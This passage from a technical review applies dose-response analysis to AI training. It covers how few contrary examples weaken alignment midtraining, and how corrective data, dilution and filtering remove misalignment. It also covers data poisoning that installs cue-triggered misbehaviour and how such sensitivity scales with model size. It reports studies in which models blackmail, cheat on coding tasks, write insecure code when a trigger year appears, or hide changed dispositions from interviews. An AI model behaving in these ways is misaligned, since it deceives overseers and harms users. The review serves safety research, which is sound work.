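More midtraining did not restore the motive. With the same 164 contrary examples, GLM followed the charter 17% of the time after a billion tokens of charter midtraining, compared with 13% after 190 million. When the fine-tuning data was ambiguous, enough midtraining kept the rate above 50%, but no dose in the tested range did so once 2% of the examples were contrary.

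Nearly every cell in these grids comes from a single run. The four control models for Gemma 3 27B indicate how noisy the results are, because they differ only in how much ordinary text they were trained on. Their rates with ambiguous fine-tuning were 40%, 32%, 26% and 43%, from least to most midtraining. The difference between 48% and 46% in the table is therefore within the noise, but the rise to 75% is probably real. The drop under contrary examples is much larger than this noise, and it appeared in three models of different sizes.

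### Why 164 examples can outweigh 190 million tokens

The ambiguous examples may have such little weight because they fit both motives equally well. Suppose a learner starts with certain odds that the charter is the right motive and updates them with each example:

final odds = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × …

Each r measures how much better that example fits the charter than the profit motive. For an ambiguous example r is 1, so 8,028 of the 8,192 examples change nothing. All of the evidence about which motive to follow comes from the 164 contrary examples, which are 2% of the data. To go from a 90% rate to a 13% rate, the odds have to fall by a factor of about 60, which requires an r of only about 0.975 for each contrary example.

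Many of the developer's 5,880 good answers may deal with questions on which a prudent adviser and a reckless one would give the same answer, such as how to open an account. On this view, those answers do nothing to offset the 120 reckless ones. The relevant share would be 120 out of all the answers where prudent and reckless advice would differ, which could be far more than 2%.

Two of the paper's other experiments do not fit this account well. In one, 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous. The two groups should have cancelled out and left the midtrained motive intact, but most of the effect of midtraining disappeared.

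The other experiment repeated earlier work in which researchers midtrained a model on a specification of how it should behave. Here the rest of the fine-tuning data unambiguously showed the model following the specification. Replacing 2% of the answers with ones that violated it still raised Qwen2.5-32B's rate of misaligned actions in simulated workplace tasks from 6% to 31%. At 20% the rate was 67%, the same as without midtraining. Midtraining did offer some protection at 2%, where the rate without it was 65%.

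Contrary examples may instead teach the model to consider a new factor, in this case the cost of following the charter. After fine-tuning with 2% profit examples, GLM followed the charter less as doing so became more expensive. After fine-tuning with ambiguous examples alone, cost made little difference. The model trained with profit examples still answered questions about the rules about as well as before, and still said that it preferred following rules to making money. A developer who measured the disposition by interviewing the model would have missed the change.

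The content of the midtraining documents also matters. About half of the usual documents worked through a concrete case, and 50 million tokens of this usual mix raised a 12-billion-parameter model's charter rate from 22% to 65%. The same number of tokens without worked cases raised it to only 37%. Part of the midtraining effect may therefore come from demonstrations much like those in fine-tuning.

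### Can there be too much midtraining?

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used midtraining to protect a model against bad data that comes later. They trained it on documents describing AIs that misbehave only in a special mode, marked by a newly invented token. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with a system prompt placing it in that mode, and tested it without the token. If the method works, the model misbehaves only in the special mode.

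They trained nine versions of a 120-billion-parameter model on 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens of these documents. Ten million tokens had little effect. With 300 million, the model gave risky advice in 26% of answers and showed broader misalignment in 19%, compared with 49% and 41% for a model that had the same fine-tuning prompts but no such midtraining. With 1.8 billion, the rates rose to 38% and 26%.

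The first part of this curve is well supported, because every model with at least 100 million tokens did much better than the unprotected one. The rise at the end is less certain, because the researchers midtrained only one model per dose. Their error bars show the variation across five fine-tuning datasets that differ in writing style, but not the variation between midtraining runs.

The only replicate is another model that the researchers trained on 300 million tokens for their main experiments, using a different sample of documents. Its rates were 21% for risky advice and 17% for broader misalignment, which differ from the first model's by 5 and 2 points. The rates at 1.8 billion tokens are 14.5 and 8 points above the averages of these two models, but two models give a poor estimate of the noise. In a t-test based on that estimate, chance alone would produce gaps at least this large about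 18% and 14% of the time. The apparent rise is even less convincing because the turning point was chosen for being the lowest of nine results.

Even if the rise is real, the content of the documents may not have caused it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that with enough data, the examples of bad behaviour start to outweigh the statement that it belongs in a special mode, but the larger doses also meant longer midtraining. Midtraining a model on the same amount of unrelated text would show how much of the rise comes from length alone. Three runs each at 300 million and 1.8 billion tokens would test the shape of the curve better than nine doses with one run each.

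The sweep also used only one later dose, about 18,000 conversations with risky advice. The best midtraining dose might be different with much less risky advice.

### When later training outweighs the early dose

Commercial models go through far more post-training than most of these experiments include. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a setup closer to commercial practice. The researchers midtrained two copies of a model similar in size to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on about 340 million tokens of either the aligned or the misaligned documents from *Alignment Pretraining*. A third copy received neither set of documents. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

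On the multiple-choice questions from the original study, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. On tests that resembled the documents less, the order did not hold. In chat tests, the two midtrained copies had similar average scores, and both did better than the third. In tests where the model acted on its own, such as coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, the three averages did not differ significantly. In both groups of tests, additional reinforcement learning changed the scores more than midtraining did.

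A study of alignment documents needs a control with misalignment documents. In the chat results, both kinds had much the same effect, and without the control OpenAI might have credited the improvement to the good examples in the alignment documents. OpenAI tested only one non-zero dose of each kind and notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

Other experiments give conflicting results on how much post-training weakens the effect of an early dose. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) tested a 120-billion-parameter model that other researchers had midtrained on documents about the principles an AI should follow. After supervised fine-tuning, the model used blackmail in 31.5% of tests, compared with 37% for a control model. The paper concludes that post-training undid much of the benefit. But after reinforcement learning the rates were 32.5% and 45%, so the gap had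 widened.

*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) tested the same set of safety documents at two stages of training and found that their effect depended on the stage. As fine-tuning data, the documents left the success rate of attempts to extract harmful answers at 22.8%, the same as for ordinary fine-tuning. As midtraining data, they reduced the rate to 7.5%, and ordinary fine-tuning afterwards added to the protection, reducing the rate to 5.4%.

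Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, held the early dose fixed and varied the later one. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents that link AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on a similar number of questions and answers with the same message. Both copies then had ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated examples. The scores come from a test of reasoning about animal welfare:

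| Later fine-tuning examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

The first 2,500 examples removed about five-sixths of the documents' advantage. If the next 2,500 had removed the same fraction of what was left, the gap would have been about 1 point, close to the measured 0.5. Three measurements are too few to establish that kind of decay, but they suggest that unrelated data can gradually weaken the effect of an early dose without contrary examples.

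The documents may have had a lasting effect even though the gap vanished, because the comparison model had learned about compassion too. Both scores also rose between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, so the later data changed the test results in other ways. The documents contained about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the answers 0.19 million, so it is hard to say how much of the initial advantage came from the format.

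Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out that their result conflicts with *Alignment Pretraining*, where the effect of the alignment documents survived post-training. They suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, since their model had already learned to follow instructions before it was trained on the documents. The size of the early dose may also explain it, because the models in *Alignment Pretraining* were trained on at least 100 times as many tokens of targeted text. Testing several amounts of documents against several amounts of later fine-tuning, starting from the same base model, would show whether the effect of a larger early dose lasts longer.

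## Removing a disposition: how much corrective data or filtering

A developer who finds the 120 reckless answers before training can filter them out or dilute them by adding good answers. One who finds them only after the chatbot misbehaves can do corrective training, which means training it further on good answers. For filtering, the dose is the number of bad answers left in the data. For dilution, it is the number of good answers trained alongside the bad ones, and for corrective training, the number of good answers that come afterwards.

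The effect of good data can depend heavily on when the model sees it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and chat, and a 20% share of code was enough for it to give misaligned answers to 22% of questions with the coding prompt. But when they trained it on the 6,000 code examples first and 10,000 chat examples afterwards, the rate was only 0.41%, even though code made up about 38% of the data.

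### Why removal does not retrace the instilling curve

Filtering reduces how many bad examples a new model sees, whereas corrective training starts from a model that has already learned from all of them. The better a model already predicts a training example, the less that example changes it. Once a misaligned model answers ordinary chat questions well, more chat data changes it little, even if it still misbehaves on prompts that look like code.

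Rao and colleagues also used their alternating rounds of risky and safe financial advice to test whether Qwen2.5-14B's earlier training affected its response to later training. Initially, about 40 safe examples removed much of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. An estimate of the corrective dose can therefore be badly wrong if the good and bad data differ in an incidental way, such as length.

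### From 140 corrective examples to 10,000

Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it further on correct data. After 35 steps on secure code, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. After 35 steps on correct health advice, a subject unrelated to the original bad data, the rate was 0.5%. The paper gives the corrective dose as 120 examples in one place and 200 in a summary table, though 35 steps of four examples each would make 140. On any of these counts, the corrective dose was about 2% to 3% of the dose that had caused the misalignment.

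The paper traces the last 0.1% to a single ambiguous case, which suggests the test had about 1,000 answers. That is too few to reliably distinguish 0.1% from 0.5%. The questions covered subjects such as health, money and power, and none of their eight categories concerned code.

In tests of a broader set of bad behaviours, every kind became less common, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps, or 720 examples. The model corrected with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one corrected with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that correct data from another subject mainly stops misalignment from spreading, while data from the same subject does more to remove the behaviour that was trained in. The developer's main worry is reckless financial advice, so the corrective examples should include financial ones.

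To compare kinds of corrective data, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built 12 datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Each dataset had good and bad answers to the same prompts. They misaligned models with the bad answers from each dataset, then corrected them with the good answers from every dataset in turn.

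Misalignment spread most strongly to prompts that shared a task with the bad data, but correction depended much less on the task. Most of the good datasets brought misalignment close to zero on a broad test of 240 prompts, whichever bad dataset the model had originally been trained on. None of those prompts were designed to resemble the bad data, so the test could easily have missed misalignment that appears only on prompts that do.

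Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then trained separate copies on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, honest chat, with three seeds at each dose. As the corrective dose grew, misalignment fell both on ordinary questions and under the coding prompt, but it never disappeared under the coding prompt. They plot the results for 100 and 1,000 examples and give exact rates only for GPT-4o at 10,000. Its rate was 0.41% with the coding prompt and between 0% and 0.1% without it, depending on the passage of the paper.

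The 0.41% rate is about ten bad answers in 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three runs). That would be weak evidence alone, but the pattern recurred in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and when the researchers used a different set of harmless examples. DeepSeek-V3.1 still gave misaligned answers under the coding prompt after about 43,000 chat examples.

The figures also suggest that the chat data greatly reduced GPT-4o's general tendency to misbehave but left the effect of coding cues about as strong as before. Before any correction, coding cues raised the misalignment rate from about 20% to 65%, which multiplies the odds of a bad answer by about 7. After 10,000 chat examples, the rate with the coding prompt was still about ten times the rate without it. This interpretation assumes that the two comparisons are equivalent. The second ratio is also very uncertain because it compares about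 ten bad answers with one, so the true figure could be below 2 or above 100.

Much more of a disposition can remain after realistic training. In an Anthropic experiment cited by Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

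Corrective data should work better if it contains the cue, because it then directly contradicts the link between the cue and the bad behaviour. A researcher could test this by correcting one copy of a misaligned model with secure code and another with the same amount of chat, then giving both the coding prompt. If the developer's reckless answers share a supplier's template, at least some of the corrective examples should use it too.

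### When dilution works and when it hides the problem

A model trained on a mix of good and bad examples can learn what distinguishes them. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, the coding prompt multiplied GPT-4o's odds of a bad answer by at least 70, compared with about 7 when the model had trained on code alone. Diluting the insecure code made the model look much safer on ordinary questions but also made its behaviour depend more on the coding prompt.

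The choice of clean data also matters. Kaczér and colleagues (2026), as cited by Dubiński and colleagues, compared ways to prevent emergent misalignment during fine-tuning. The most effective was to mix in general instruction examples that are likely under an aligned model and unlikely under a misaligned one. Dubiński and colleagues point out that this is still dilution, which can hide misalignment from tests that lack the right cue. Clean data can even create a cue-dependent disposition, as it did in the German experiment by Clarke and colleagues.

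### What slips through a filter

No filter catches everything, so the useful question is how much harm the missed examples still do. The minimum share of bad examples that a filter has to catch is

required catch rate = 1 − (largest tolerable amount / amount present)

Suppose 120 of a developer's 6,000 training examples (2%) are reckless answers, and the developer can tolerate 60. A filter that catches half of them is then good enough. In a set of 600,000 examples, the same 2% share is 12,000 reckless answers. If the number of bad examples determines the harm, the developer can still tolerate only 60, so the filter has to catch 99.5%. If their share determines the harm, the developer can tolerate 1% of the set, or 6,000, and catching half is still enough. The stricter requirement applies to behaviours such as the nonsense output that about 250 documents could instil in datasets of any tested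 size.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from learning medicine. They used a classifier to mark individual medical tokens in the pretraining text, then either skipped those tokens during training or replaced them with a placeholder. With replacement, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were removed instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

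The classifier achieved this despite mislabelling 11% of tokens, measured against the researchers' reference labels. To simulate worse classifiers, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random and trained models with up to 521 million parameters on data filtered with the altered labels. The first small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases had a progressively smaller effect.

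Simple arithmetic helps explain the steep start. If a classifier misses 10% of medical tokens and a researcher flips one label in ten, the share that slips through becomes

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

Randomly flipping a tenth of the labels nearly doubles the amount of medical text left in the data. When a filter misses half of the targeted data, random flips don't change the share it misses.

A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor classifier. Rathi and Radford tested filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Stricter filters removed proportionally more medical knowledge than other knowledge, and large enough models could learn most of the other knowledge from the remaining tokens. Stricter filtering also made performance somewhat worse on everything.

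A model needs a lot of text to learn medicine but may need far fewer examples to learn a disposition, so these results could overstate how well filters work when they miss some of the data. One of Clarke and colleagues' controls gives a rough idea of the effect on a disposition. After training on 600 examples of obsolete bird names mixed with 20,000 clean ones, Gemma 3 4B answered in a 19th-century manner 77.3% of the time when the prompt named Michael. With 100 obsolete-name examples and the same total number of examples, the rate was 7.7%. Removing five-sixths of the targeted data cut the rate by about nine-tenths, slightly more than a proportional drop.

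Real filters are more likely to miss subtle errors than obvious ones, and Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than obviously wrong advice did. The missed examples may also share a style that the classifier fails to recognise, and that style could become a cue for misaligned behaviour.

A filter that looks for visible bad behaviour can fail completely if the trait also spreads through harmless-looking text. Askin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on data from reward-hacking models became misaligned even after the episodes of reward hacking were filtered out. In their own experiments, a student model became misaligned even when it wrote all its own training text and a misaligned teacher model only scored the tokens. A content filter would have nothing to remove in that case, so the developer would have to replace the teacher.

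### Whether filtering makes later correction harder

Li and colleagues found that including some toxic text in pretraining made their models easier to steer away from toxicity. The toxic text also helped when they gave all the models the same corrective training, either supervised fine-tuning or training to prefer the better of two answers. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts about demographic groups.

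| Share of 4chan posts in pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

Before correction, the model pretrained without 4chan posts scored 41.4 and the model pretrained with 10% scored 49.5. The same preference training lowered the first score by about 2.5 points and the second by 22, so whether a corrective dose is large enough can depend on what the model was pretrained on. The differences after supervised fine-tuning are less than 2 points and could easily be noise, since Li and colleagues trained only two models at each share of 4chan data.

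Steering gave an even larger advantage. Weak steering reduced the 10% model's score to 16.3, below the 19.8 that strong steering achieved in the clean model, and did less damage to general text prediction. The models also became harder to attack. With strong steering, prompts designed to elicit harmful answers succeeded in 46% of cases on the clean model and 38.5% on the 10% model, though with 200 prompts that gap could be due to chance.

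Rathi and Radford found no such drawback when they filtered individual medical tokens out of the training data. After both models were trained in the same way to refuse medical questions, the model trained with medical tokens replaced refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not start refusing other questions. They suggest that a filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, whereas toxic text often uses familiar words in a toxic way.

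Reckless financial advice resembles toxicity in this respect, because it uses the same vocabulary as prudent advice. Li and colleagues' result is therefore the more relevant warning for dispositions, though it comes from small models and one kind of toxicity. The result doesn't justify leaving the 120 answers in, because the developer would be adding them during fine-tuning and might not apply a strong correction afterwards.

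### A benchmark dose for removal

A benchmark dose for removal should be the smallest amount of corrective data that brings the response rate down to a stated level on both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the targeted data:

removal dose = smallest c for which P_ordinary(c) ≤ L and P_cued(c) ≤ L

Here c is the number of corrective examples and L is the highest tolerable rate. The rates should also stay below L at larger doses, because they can rise again.

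Dropping the second condition can make the dose look slightly smaller or far smaller, depending on how the correction works. Suppose L is 0.2% and a model starts with 20% bad answers on ordinary prompts and 65% on prompts with a cue. Suppose also that the corrective data lowers the odds of a bad answer by the same factor on both kinds of prompt, so the cue's effect never weakens.

| How the odds of a bad answer fall | Dose for ordinary prompts only | Dose for both kinds of prompt |
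|---|---|---|
| Tenfold with every 100 corrective examples | 210 | 300 |
| In proportion to 1 / (1 + c/2) | 250 | 1,850 |
| Tenfold with every 100 examples, but ordinary prompts never fall below 0.05% | 220 | No dose is enough |

In the last row, the cue keeps the rate at about 0.37% no matter how much corrective data the developer adds. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would see almost the same dose in all three cases.

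The published experiments suggest a large gap as well. Wang and colleagues' 140 examples of secure code were enough to meet a limit of 0.2% bad answers on ordinary questions, but Dubiński and colleagues' 10,000 chat examples were not enough to meet it on questions with the coding prompt. That is at least a 70-fold difference, although part of it may come from the different corrective data, questions and judges. The 0.41% measured with the coding prompt would meet a limit of 0.5%, but ten bad answers in 2,400 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.7%, even if the answers are independent.

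For removal, the cautious estimate is the upper end of the interval (the BMDU) rather than the lower end (the BMDL), because the mistake to avoid is using too little corrective data. If the cued rate is still above the limit at the largest dose tested, the BMDU is unknown. It is then safer to return to the model from before the bad fine-tuning and retrain it on filtered data.

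## Carrying a curve from one model to another

A dose-response curve with six doses and three runs at each takes 18 training runs. One run of the 120-billion-parameter model that O'Brien and colleagues used, from midtraining to the final fine-tuning, took about 690 hours on a GH200, a high-end AI chip, so the whole curve would take more than 12,000 hours. A developer can produce such a curve for a small model but usually has to make decisions about a large one, so it has to extrapolate, as toxicologists do when they use results from rats to set limits for people.

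### Relative potency

Two curves are easiest to compare through the doses that produce the same response:

relative potency = dose needed in the small model / dose needed in the large model

A relative potency of 4 means that the large model needs only a quarter of the dose. This number converts the whole curve if stretching the dose axis of one curve turns it into the other. On a logarithmic dose axis, such curves are parallel. According to *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy*, S-shaped curves are parallel only if they have the same maximum and steepness n, which is rare for drugs. The response at zero dose must also match.

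All three curves in the table are log-logistic. The small model has an ED50 at a 40% share and a steepness of n = 2. Both versions of the large model have an ED50 at a 10% share, but only the first has the same steepness as the small model.

| Benchmark response | Small model's dose | Large model's dose, n = 2 | Relative potency | Large model's dose, n = 1 | Relative potency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
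| 50% | 40% | 10% | 4 | 10% | 4 |
| 10% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 4 | 1.1% | 12 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 4 | 0.1% | 40 |

If the two curves are equally steep, the ratio of benchmark doses is 4 at every benchmark response. RIVM argued in its dispute with EFSA that this ratio should not depend on the benchmark response when the curves for two populations have the same shape. If the steepness differs, a developer who measured the ratio at a 50% response and applied it at 1% would set a limit ten times too high.

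If two models' curves have different maximums, some doses in one model have no equivalent in the other, as *Additive Dose Response Models* points out. For example, if misalignment levels off at 20% in a small model and 60% in a large one, no dose in the small model matches the dose that produces 40% in the large one.

Laboratories that test the strength of medicines therefore check the shape of the curves first. In *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab*, a study of a cancer drug, the statisticians required the upper limit, range and slope of two curves to agree within set bounds before they fitted both curves together and estimated one relative potency. Finding no significant difference between the slopes would be a weaker check, because a developer with few runs could easily miss a large difference.

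### Safety factors as a fallback

Without a curve for the large model, the developer could divide the small model's BMDL by 10, the factor toxicologists use for differences between species. If the small model's BMDL were a 20% share, the large model's limit would be 2%. The developer's current share is already 2%, so there would be no margin for other uncertainties.

A factor of 10 assumes that the large model is at most ten times as sensitive as the small one. In the table's example with unequal steepness, this holds at a 50% response but fails slightly at 10% and badly at 1%. *Combined Exposure to Multiple Mycotoxins* notes that the true difference between animals and people may be larger or smaller than the default factor, and may vary between compounds. For models, it may vary between dispositions, and there is little evidence yet for choosing 10 over any other number. The method also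 needs a measurable effect in the small model, since otherwise there is no BMDL to divide.

### Do larger models respond more to the same dose?

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, an early systematic comparison, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples. Targeted examples made up 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2% of each set, or at most 100 examples. The three kinds of targeted data trained models to comply with harmful requests, to show political bias, and to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

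After five passes through the data, larger models had generally picked up more of the behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of about 0.15 for harmful requests and 0.09 for political bias (assuming the regression used natural logarithms, as the paper's graphs suggest). The rise for insecure code, about 0.06, was not statistically significant. In one series, Gemma 2, the larger models seemed less susceptible, perhaps because the smallest was unusually easy to influence.

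These figures show how much higher the larger models' curves were, averaged over the doses. Calculating relative potency requires the horizontal distance between the curves, which also depends on their steepness. Bowen and colleagues used one learning rate for all 24 models, so some of the trend could reflect how well that rate suited each size.

Later work on emergent misalignment broadly supports the trend. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They also tested GPT-4o, using an outside estimate of its size. Larger models tended to show a larger gap in alignment, with a correlation of 0.67. The only open models that became misaligned with both random seeds were the two above 200 billion parameters that had already been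 post-trained. Three others became misaligned with one seed.

Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that emergent misalignment requires a minimum model capacity. Their medical experiment makes a general cut-off at 200 billion parameters unlikely, because all 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned. The correlation with size was even stronger in that experiment, at 0.90. Part of the difference between the two experiments may come from the test, whose questions about harm and safety are closer to medical advice than to code. The cut-off for code could therefore be a limit on what the test can detect.

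Their saved checkpoints also allow a rough comparison of doses. The table gives the number of insecure examples each model had been trained on at its last checkpoint without significant misalignment, calculated at 128 examples per step.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, before post-training | 671 billion | Not misaligned | 4,600 |
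| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 3,100 | 1,500 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | Not misaligned | 3,600 |

The two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 have the same number of parameters, but with the second seed, one lasted 4.5 times as long as the other. Qwen3's two runs differed by a factor of 2. A relative potency based only on parameter count would not account for either difference. Checkpoints are also an imperfect substitute for separate doses.

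Learning rate could explain some of the apparent effect of model size. When Schreiber and Goldstein retrained GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate, misalignment fell by 76.5%, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. They set a separate rate for each open model using standard rules of thumb. To compare sensitivity fairly, a researcher would need to show that the models had learned the narrow task equally well.

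### Midtraining effects that did not carry over

O'Brien and colleagues had protected a 120-billion-parameter model with special-mode midtraining. They tried the same method on models with 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family, again using about 300 million tokens of documents. The smaller model did not benefit consistently. The larger one became less misaligned on broad tests but still gave risky advice about as often as before.

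The amount and type of documents had been tuned only for the 120-billion-parameter model. At 550 billion, documents about harmless behaviour, such as relating every question to baking, worked about as well as documents about unsafe behaviour. The improvement at that size may therefore have little to do with what the documents taught about misbehaviour.

One dose at each of the other two sizes is too few to tell whether the curve moved along the dose axis or changed shape. One simple explanation for a shift is that a larger model needs proportionally more tokens. If so, the 550-billion model's dose was equivalent to about 65 million tokens in the 120-billion model, between the 10 million that had little effect there and the 100 million that clearly helped, so a weak result would not be surprising. But a proportional rule does not explain the failure in the 30-billion model, whose dose was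 equivalent to 1.2 billion tokens, an amount at which the 120-billion model was still well protected.

Baines and colleagues saw a similar failure with small models. The table shows how often models followed the charter after ambiguous fine-tuning, alongside controls midtrained only on ordinary text.

| Model | Midtraining tokens | Tokens per 1,000 parameters | Charter midtraining | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
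| Gemma 3 4B | 50 million | 12.5 | 12% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 19 million | 1.6 | 49% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | 4.2 | 65% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 million | 1.9 | 62% | 26% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 190 million | 1.7 | 90% | 37% |

The 4-billion-parameter model also showed no effect at 1 million or 5 million tokens, although it received the most tokens per parameter of any model in the table. It could do the task, since it followed the charter in about 95% of cases when all its fine-tuning examples favoured the charter. A developer who studied only this model might have concluded that midtraining does nothing, and no safety factor would have corrected that mistake.

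Baines and colleagues describe the 4-billion model as unaffected at every dose, but their full results include an exception. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured the charter, the model followed it 26% of the time after 50 million tokens of charter midtraining, compared with 11% for the control. This result comes from a single run of each model. If it holds up, midtraining did have an effect on the small model that ambiguous examples could not reveal.

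The experiments on memorised biographies give a reason to expect such gaps. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* reports that, when biographies made up a fixed share of the training data, accuracy rose rapidly to above 60% once models passed a certain size. That size was smaller when the share was larger. A small model can therefore be on the flat part of its curve at a share that teaches a larger model most of the facts.

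The curves may not be parallel even when every model responds. Two power-law curves are parallel on a logarithmic dose axis only if they have the same exponent, and the exponent that Halder and colleagues fitted for corrupted text changed with model size. No single relative potency would therefore convert one of those curves into another, though curves for dispositions may behave differently.

### Which measure of the dose might transfer

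If the benchmark dose, expressed in the right measure, were the same across model sizes, a developer could carry it over without knowing the relative potency. Four measures are plausible: the number of targeted examples, their share of the data, the number of targeted tokens per parameter, and the number of training steps that include targeted data.

Telling the measures apart requires models whose parameter count, dataset size and batch size grow at different rates. Suppose a researcher trains models with 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters on 10,000, 30,000 and 90,000 examples, in batches of 20, 40 and 80. The targeted examples are all the same length and make up a tenth of every batch that contains any. If the benchmark dose in the smallest model is 200 examples, each measure predicts a different pattern of doses across the three models.

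| What stays constant | 2 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion | Exponent δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of targeted examples | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Steps with targeted data | 200 | 400 | 800 | 0.5 |
| Share of the data | 200 | 600 | 1,800 | 0.8 |
| Targeted tokens per parameter | 200 | 800 | 3,200 | 1 |

The last column comes from fitting the power law

benchmark dose = k × Nᵟ

where N is the number of parameters and k is a constant. A negative δ would mean that larger models need fewer targeted examples, which none of the four measures predicts but which the trend in Bowen and colleagues' results makes plausible. The estimates would have to be fairly precise. For the largest model, the predictions for share and tokens per parameter differ by a factor of only 1.8, about the width of the rough 90% interval calculated earlier from Kaplan's results.

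Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed to instil nonsense output was nearly constant across model sizes, which is the clearest evidence for any of these measures. Their main comparison used 20 training tokens per parameter at every size. If the requirement were a constant share of the data, or a constant number of targeted tokens per parameter, the largest model would have needed about 22 times as many documents as the smallest. The results contradict both predictions for this behaviour.

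For broader dispositions, it is not yet clear whether to match doses by total tokens or by tokens per parameter. In Baines and colleagues' table, 50 million tokens had similar effects in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, which fits matching by total tokens. But doses that were similar per parameter, 19 million tokens in the smaller model and 50 million in the larger, also multiplied the odds of following the charter by similar factors (4.4 and 4.6). The controls varied too much to tell from these runs which measure is better. In a separate experiment with an invented programming language, they increased the midtraining dose in proportion to model size, which assumed the per-parameter rule without testing it. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, it is also unclear whether to count all the parameters or only the active ones.

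Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, offer a method researchers could adapt. They trained 255 models over a hundredfold range of computing power and fitted a power law to the ratio of errors on two kinds of text. They varied computing power, not the dose of targeted data, so their fits do not give relative potencies. In one set of models, errors on Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a percentage point of each other. At the top of the range, models did about 5% worse on Nigerian English than on American English, but only about 2% worse on Singaporean English. Risk-related behaviours also followed different paths as computing power grew, so researchers would probably have to estimate δ separately for each disposition.

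## Designing a study with few training runs

To learn how a benchmark dose changes with model size, a developer needs a separate dose-response curve for each model, so each curve rarely gets many runs. With 24 runs, they could train six models at each of four doses or one at each of 24 doses. The choice of doses can matter as much as the number of runs, because a run at a badly chosen dose adds almost nothing to the estimate.

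### What each dose can reveal

The S-shaped curve with a free maximum has four unknown parameters: the background rate P₀, the maximum M, the ED50 and the steepness n. A run at a given dose helps estimate a parameter only if changing that parameter would change the response at that dose. The table shows how many percentage points the response moves when one parameter changes a little, starting from a P₀ of 1%, an M of 40%, an ED50 of a 30% share and an n of 2.

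| Change | At 0% | At 18% | At 50% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background rises from 1% to 2% | +1.0 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Maximum rises from 40% to 44% | 0 | +1.1 | +2.9 | +3.7 |
| ED50 rises from 30% to 33% | 0 | −1.4 | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| Steepness rises from 2 to 2.4 | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 | +1.2 |

Runs at zero dose measure only the background, and runs at 100% are the most informative about the maximum. A higher ED50 lowers the response at both 18% and 50%, while a steeper curve lowers it at 18% but raises it at 50%, so telling the two apart requires runs at both doses.

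The curve has four unknown parameters, and each dose level gives one equation. With only three levels, many curves would fit the average results exactly, however many runs the developer did at each level. More and colleagues likewise ask for at least four doses, including zero, unless the assessor has earlier evidence about some of the parameters.

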